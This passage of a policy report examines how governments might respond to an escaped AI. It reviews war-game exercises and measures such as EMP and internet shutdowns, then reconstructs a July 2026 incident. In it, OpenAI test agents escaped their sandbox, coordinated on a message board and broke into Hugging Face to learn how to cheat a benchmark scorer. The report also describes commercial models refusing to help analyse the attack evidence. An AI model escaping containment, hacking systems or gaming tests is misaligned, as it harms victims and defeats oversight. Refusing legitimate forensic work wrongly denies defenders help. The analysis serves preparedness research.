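The European officials whom Shamir and colleagues studied were fighting criminals, but they too had to decide whom to share threat intelligence with. Some proposals restricted it to small groups of trusted countries, and others shared it widely, including with potential adversaries. Secrecy is attractive when the information reveals which hospitals are vulnerable or how an intelligence service learned of the threat.

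When a model escapes, governments have a stronger reason to share information widely, because a country that does not know what to look for will go on hosting copies. Officials could send every government a description of how to recognise the model, but tell only close allies which of their own systems it had broken into. Even this would carry some risk, because some countries might use the description to find a copy and keep it.

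The officials also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues' ready-made treaties would meet this need. A useful treaty could be very short. Each government would promise to isolate an identified server within a few hours of a request and to leave disputes over compensation until later.

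The officials' leverage over FlowGPT's developer was of little use once the open-weight rival appeared in turn 2. Shamir and colleagues add that open-weight models are harder to monitor and to fit with safeguards.

An escaped model, or a human admirer, could publish the model's weights. Responders would then have to deal with the people running copies as well as the servers, and many of those people would have broken no local law. Some would run the model out of curiosity, and others because it was useful and free. Deleting copies would not eliminate the model while volunteers kept making new ones. Governments would have to concentrate on whoever had enough chips to run it at a dangerous scale, and on protecting the systems it might attack.

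### Electromagnetic pulse and other options with worldwide reach

RAND's players discussed counterattacks as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons. The after-action report lists the idea without assessing it. Vermeer, a co-author, assessed it in the RAND paper published a month later, along with shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI. He chose measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

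The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear warheads detonated too high for the blast to reach people, and it would induce high voltages in wires. The field would peak at about 50,000 volts per metre, putting 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, which could destroy a small component. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the same wire inside would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres may be well shielded in this way, so the weapon could do more harm to the power grid than to the AI's chips, though nobody can be sure without detonating one.

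A single warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be staggered because the atmosphere needs time to recover between bursts. Without prior agreement, the explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might also recover sooner than people would. Vermeer concludes that if responders know which sites to target, cutting the power to those sites would probably be better.

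Shutting down the internet sounds gentler, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | How it would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes | The largest network companies stop announcing the paths that traffic follows | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes |
| Disable the address book | The 12 organisations that run the root servers, which help turn website names into numerical addresses, switch them off | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use the numbers directly |
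| Cut the physical links | Crews disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links |

The domain name system, the internet's address book, is the easiest target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But domain names exist mainly for human convenience, so losing them might hamper the responders more than the AI. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest internet exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, which would slow an AI that needed to move large files of weights between continents. Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, public safety and industry. The copies would also keep running, and people would have to search for them without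 the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is relatively more likely to work, despite its dangers. A government could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the compute it could steal. Krueger's fellow players gave up this advantage in compute when they unplugged everything.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so preventing that situation is paramount. This finding covers only the sudden, unilateral measures he studied. He adds that countries that had planned together could respond with many local actions instead. In the illustration above, these actions would raise the share of copies within reach without requiring nuclear weapons.

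### Whether the games assume an AI that nobody can beat

The players may have lost because of how the designers set up the exercises. In RAND's script, the agents spread worldwide in a week whatever the committee does, so the players who thought an effective response nearly impossible were partly reacting to the script. The Washington players conceded to an AI whose next move nobody had specified. In the China-led game, the AI gained power partly through persuasion, as leaders came to rely on AI advisers, but the player who described the game was unsure that real systems would be so persuasive.

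Much of this is fair. Humans can win the AI Futures game, as the American-led pause showed, but only after its designers gave them an unusually capable government.

Copies of a model in other countries could be hard to remove even if the model is not very capable. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers around the world. Security companies and internet authorities in many countries worked together to stop its operators from using it, yet hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected years later. The worm could not plan or persuade anyone, but it survived because many owners did not clean their computers. A frontier model is far larger than a worm and could hide on fewer computers, which is a reason to expect containment to work better, at least until smaller models become dangerous too.

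Gruetzemacher relies on hardening infrastructure beforehand to counter a more capable AI. People do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if its survival depends on things it cannot get through intelligence alone. An AI operating worldwide needs data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and engineers can put physical switches and cryptographic locks on many of these. Gruetzemacher builds on work by RAND researchers that aims to leave such an AI with only attacks that often fail or get noticed, such as persuading a person to help it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes the RAND researchers' hope of designing practical safeguards for "U.S. critical and digital infrastructure".

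Hardening its own systems is a plausible programme for one country, provided the locks have no flaws and guards do not open them. It would protect American water plants from copies running anywhere, but it would not remove those copies. An AI kept out of American factories could still use unprotected ones elsewhere, so governments that harden their own systems would have good reason to help poorer countries do the same.

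## The OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 compared with the rehearsals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. CNAS (2026) called it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping a test, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking another company. Nobody died, but the people involved had to do several things that players in the exercises had rehearsed, including working out who was behind an attack and stopping the agents.

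### An escape in pursuit of a test score

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents apart and off the internet.

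Some of the tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found they could leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

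The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

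The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package server. They then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

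### What people noticed, and when

The table sets the agents' actions beside what people knew at the time. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | An alert led staff to the test, and they let it continue |
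| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
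| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies connected the events |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |
| 23 July | | A White House official said the President's technology adviser had been briefed |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, the staff on call traced unusual network activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, they found that the agents had taken over the package server, so they took it offline, told its maker about the flaw and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

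Gruetzemacher warns against restarting systems before removing the threat. The staff appear to have done this, although they thought they were repairing a server. Rebuilding the server also could not undo the agents' training. The agents that set up the new message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents were using the old board.

### Identifying the source

Within days of finding the intrusion, Hugging Face settled part of the question that RAND's players debated in turn 1. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July stated that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that the company's AI tools went through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours.

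Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not tell which model had powered them, or whether the attackers had used a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. The evidence fitted a criminal gang with a good model just as well as an escape, so a cabinet reading the disclosure on 16 July would have had to keep both possibilities open. Few people would have guessed that the agents were trying to pass a test, and the stolen passwords and source code would probably have made the cabinet suspect spies or thieves.

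Calling the developers would not have helped at that stage. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. If an official had asked OpenAI that day whether the agents were its own, it would probably have said no, believing that to be true.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a different attack. On 19 July, it was alerted to agents breaking into its own research systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. The two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran a command on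 Hugging Face's systems. This might have taken much longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems.

RAND's players wanted the government to invest in rapid attribution, but in this case the two companies identified the source within about a day of the alert by comparing their own records. A trusted place for victims and developers to match stolen credentials and server names might have let them identify it on 16 July, at far less expense than a new intelligence capability.

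### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

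Stopping the underlying models took longer. According to the company's technical report, by 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models involved, and had locked down the weights. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A developer can turn off one test in hours but may still lack a complete list of where its models are running.

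The agents ran commands on other companies' machines and left a program on Hugging Face's servers that relayed their instructions. OpenAI's technical report does not describe any copy of the weights leaving the company. The models apparently kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them without finding a server abroad or asking another government for help.

Removing what the agents had left behind was harder. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack on the package server and used them to get administrator access again. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI deliberately hiding parts of itself for later, but in this case leftover files were enough to help a model that had taken no part in the original attack.

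### What the developer shared

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The report does not mention notifying any government agency, although the White House knew by 23 July. Officials may have received more in private, but if they had only what OpenAI published, they waited five weeks after the first public disclosure to learn that the company had missed warnings in June.

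Early accounts also understated what had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators recalls suspecting that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled accounts of something ordinary. Instead, the investigators found large teams of agents that were never meant to interact.

The outside investigation is a rare example of the independent checking that the European officials lacked when they had to rely on their national champion. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

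The arrangement still left OpenAI with a lot of control. The company could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigation covered neither OpenAI's response nor the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say the report notes any important information OpenAI removed. A government investigator with a legal right to the records would not depend on companies' invitations.

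### The government's part

The first public federal response came on 23 July, when a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the President's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises on policy and does not respond to cyberattacks. Under the 2016 plan, the FBI and CISA would have led the federal response. In its report, OpenAI credits its own teams, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood, and affected companies, but names no government agency among those that helped.

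The government does not appear to have used any legal power to stop the agents. In June it had made Anthropic cut off foreign users over what its models might help people do, but in July it apparently issued no order to OpenAI, whose models had broken into another company. A practical reason was that OpenAI was willing to shut the models down and owned the computers they ran on. The case therefore doesn't show what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

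On 4 August, White House staff met the leading AI companies to discuss the voluntary review framework from the June executive order, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the details would go only to participating companies. Tucker wrote about these secret safety measures the next day. Democrats were still asking to see the framework in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

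The framework might not have covered the July agents anyway. The June order concerned reviews before a model's public release, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Unless the unpublished text also covers models that companies use only internally, a similar break-in could happen again without any government tester having seen the model.

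A group of senators had written on 3 August to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and the National Cyber Director (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The number of recipients suggests that the senators did not know who was in charge either.

The senators' complaint about "ad hoc" decisions was mainly about the administration's intervention in June. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, they accept that the administration may have had real security concerns when it intervened, but object to standards that are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", and mention export controls as an example. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, they used the Hugging Face break-in to make a different point, that the federal government "cannot be passive". Together, the complaints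 describe a government that acted abruptly in June and hardly at all in July. Clear rules about when to intervene might have addressed both complaints.

Other members of Congress had to ask the company for information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to request a briefing, noting that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". In September, senators of both parties were still demanding information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The voluntary federal practices for rogue-agent incidents that Townsend describes came in October, three months after the break-in.

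By then several people had proposed ways to prevent a repeat. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found deep flaws in both the frontier developers' cybersecurity and the rules that govern those developers. A summary of the paper by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements. Of these, mandatory reporting would probably have made the most difference in July, but only once OpenAI understood what its staff had found. Containment standards could have applied from the first escape in May. In late November Fischer and Presta (2026) noted in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

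### How far the comparison goes

The July break-in was much milder than the scenarios in the exercises. It caused no deaths and hit no water plants or power stations. Once OpenAI had traced the agents, officials knew who the developer was, and it cooperated and was based in their own country. Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the break-in does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. It does fit deviation, the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control.

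Some critics doubt that the break-in deserves even that much attention. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, as saying that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take the danger as a sign of power. Others found the result unsurprising because people had chosen to turn off safeguards. The criticism is fair about the company's incentives, but the later disclosures revealed embarrassing mistakes, and Hugging Face and outside investigators documented much of the attack themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

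Several problems that players had worried about did appear on a small scale. One group of RAND's players had feared compromised communications, and the July agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system and private network. The agents could have used these to read defenders' messages, though they are not reported to have done so. The players' dependence on the developer was also realistic, as was their difficulty in telling whether an AI was acting alone or had been sent by somebody.

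Other rehearsed problems never arose. Officials did not have to choose between confronting China and asking for its help, because the companies identified the source before the incident became a diplomatic matter. No one had to disconnect a data centre full of other people's work or calm a frightened public, so the incident provides little evidence of whether the government could do those things. The agents were pursuing a test score and made no known attempt to copy themselves elsewhere, so no one had to deal with the hardest part of the rehearsed scenarios.

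The exercises gave far less attention to the possibility that the developer would not notice the problem. Wasil and colleagues worried about warnings stalling inside the government, but in July the warning stalled inside OpenAI. Staff on call thought they were seeing a technical fault or a misbehaving test, and OpenAI says that the importance of the agents' message board "was not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Even the Institute for Security and Technology's game, the closest rehearsal, began with an incident that somebody already suspected. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the same institute in December, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

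Safeguards also hindered the AI-enabled defence that RAND's players had wanted. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety controls treated the evidence as potentially harmful and blocked the work. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. An American government that wants AI-enabled defences in a crisis should therefore arrange in advance for investigators to have models that will analyse the evidence. It could test the arrangement cheaply by giving a few security teams the records of a past attack and seeing which models refuse to read them.
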